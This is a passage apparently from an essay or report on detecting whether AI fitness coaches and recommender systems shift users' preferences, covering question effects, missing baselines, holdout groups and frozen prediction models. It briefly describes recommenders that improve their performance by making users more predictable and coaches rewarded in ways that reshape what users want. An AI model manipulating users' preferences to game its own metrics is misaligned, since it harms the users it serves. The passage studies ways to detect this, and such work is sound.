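These trials measured behaviour, and a question can affect what someone says she prefers even if it doesn't affect what she does. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the preferences people express depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If a coach asks Mara to rate swimming in March and to choose between swimming and walking in June, the change of question could explain a change in her answer. Asking the same question each time avoids this problem, but she may then repeat her earlier answer to be consistent.

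In a randomised trial, both groups answer the same questions, so any effect the questions have equally on both groups cancels out in the comparison. The effect doesn't fully cancel if the questions have more influence on people with a visible count, for instance by reminding them to check it. Researchers can test for this by questioning a random half of each group only at the end. An agent that questions its user every day has no such comparison, so it also has to account for the influence of its own questions.

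### Missing baselines and the question of legitimacy

Every test in this section compares people with a baseline, and good baselines are becoming harder to find. A teenager who got her first tracker at eleven will have no adult baseline from before she was tracked. If a company withholds its coach from her, she will still see other apps' recommendations and hear friends talk about their totals. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* found little change in people's activity during monitoring, but its researchers acknowledge that monitoring could have raised activity by a constant amount from the first day. The tests in this section would likewise miss any influence that began before their records did.

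A trial can still show whether one coach leaves people like the teenager enjoying exercise less than another does, even if nobody knows what she would have been like without any technology. That may be enough to choose between the coaches, but not to tell how much of what she now wants came from either.

If a system gets better at predicting someone, it may also have changed her. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that a recommender can improve its performance by making its users more predictable. A company could check for this by keeping an old version of its prediction model without updating it. If the old model becomes more accurate for coached users but not for the holdout group, the coached users have changed, since the model has not. They may have become more predictable because they now have a routine they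 like, or because the coach has narrowed their choices.

None of these measurements shows whether a change was legitimate, just as no one could tell Bob from Diana by the numbers in Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model. Ana's new love of walking and Dan's loss of interest in racing could be equally far from their baselines, equally lasting and equally easy to distinguish from noise. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what Dan's coach was rewarded for and what it told him. It would also help to know his meta-preferences, meaning what he wanted his preferences to become. If asked now, Dan would answer as someone content with short runs, so the coach would have had to ask him before it set his first goal.
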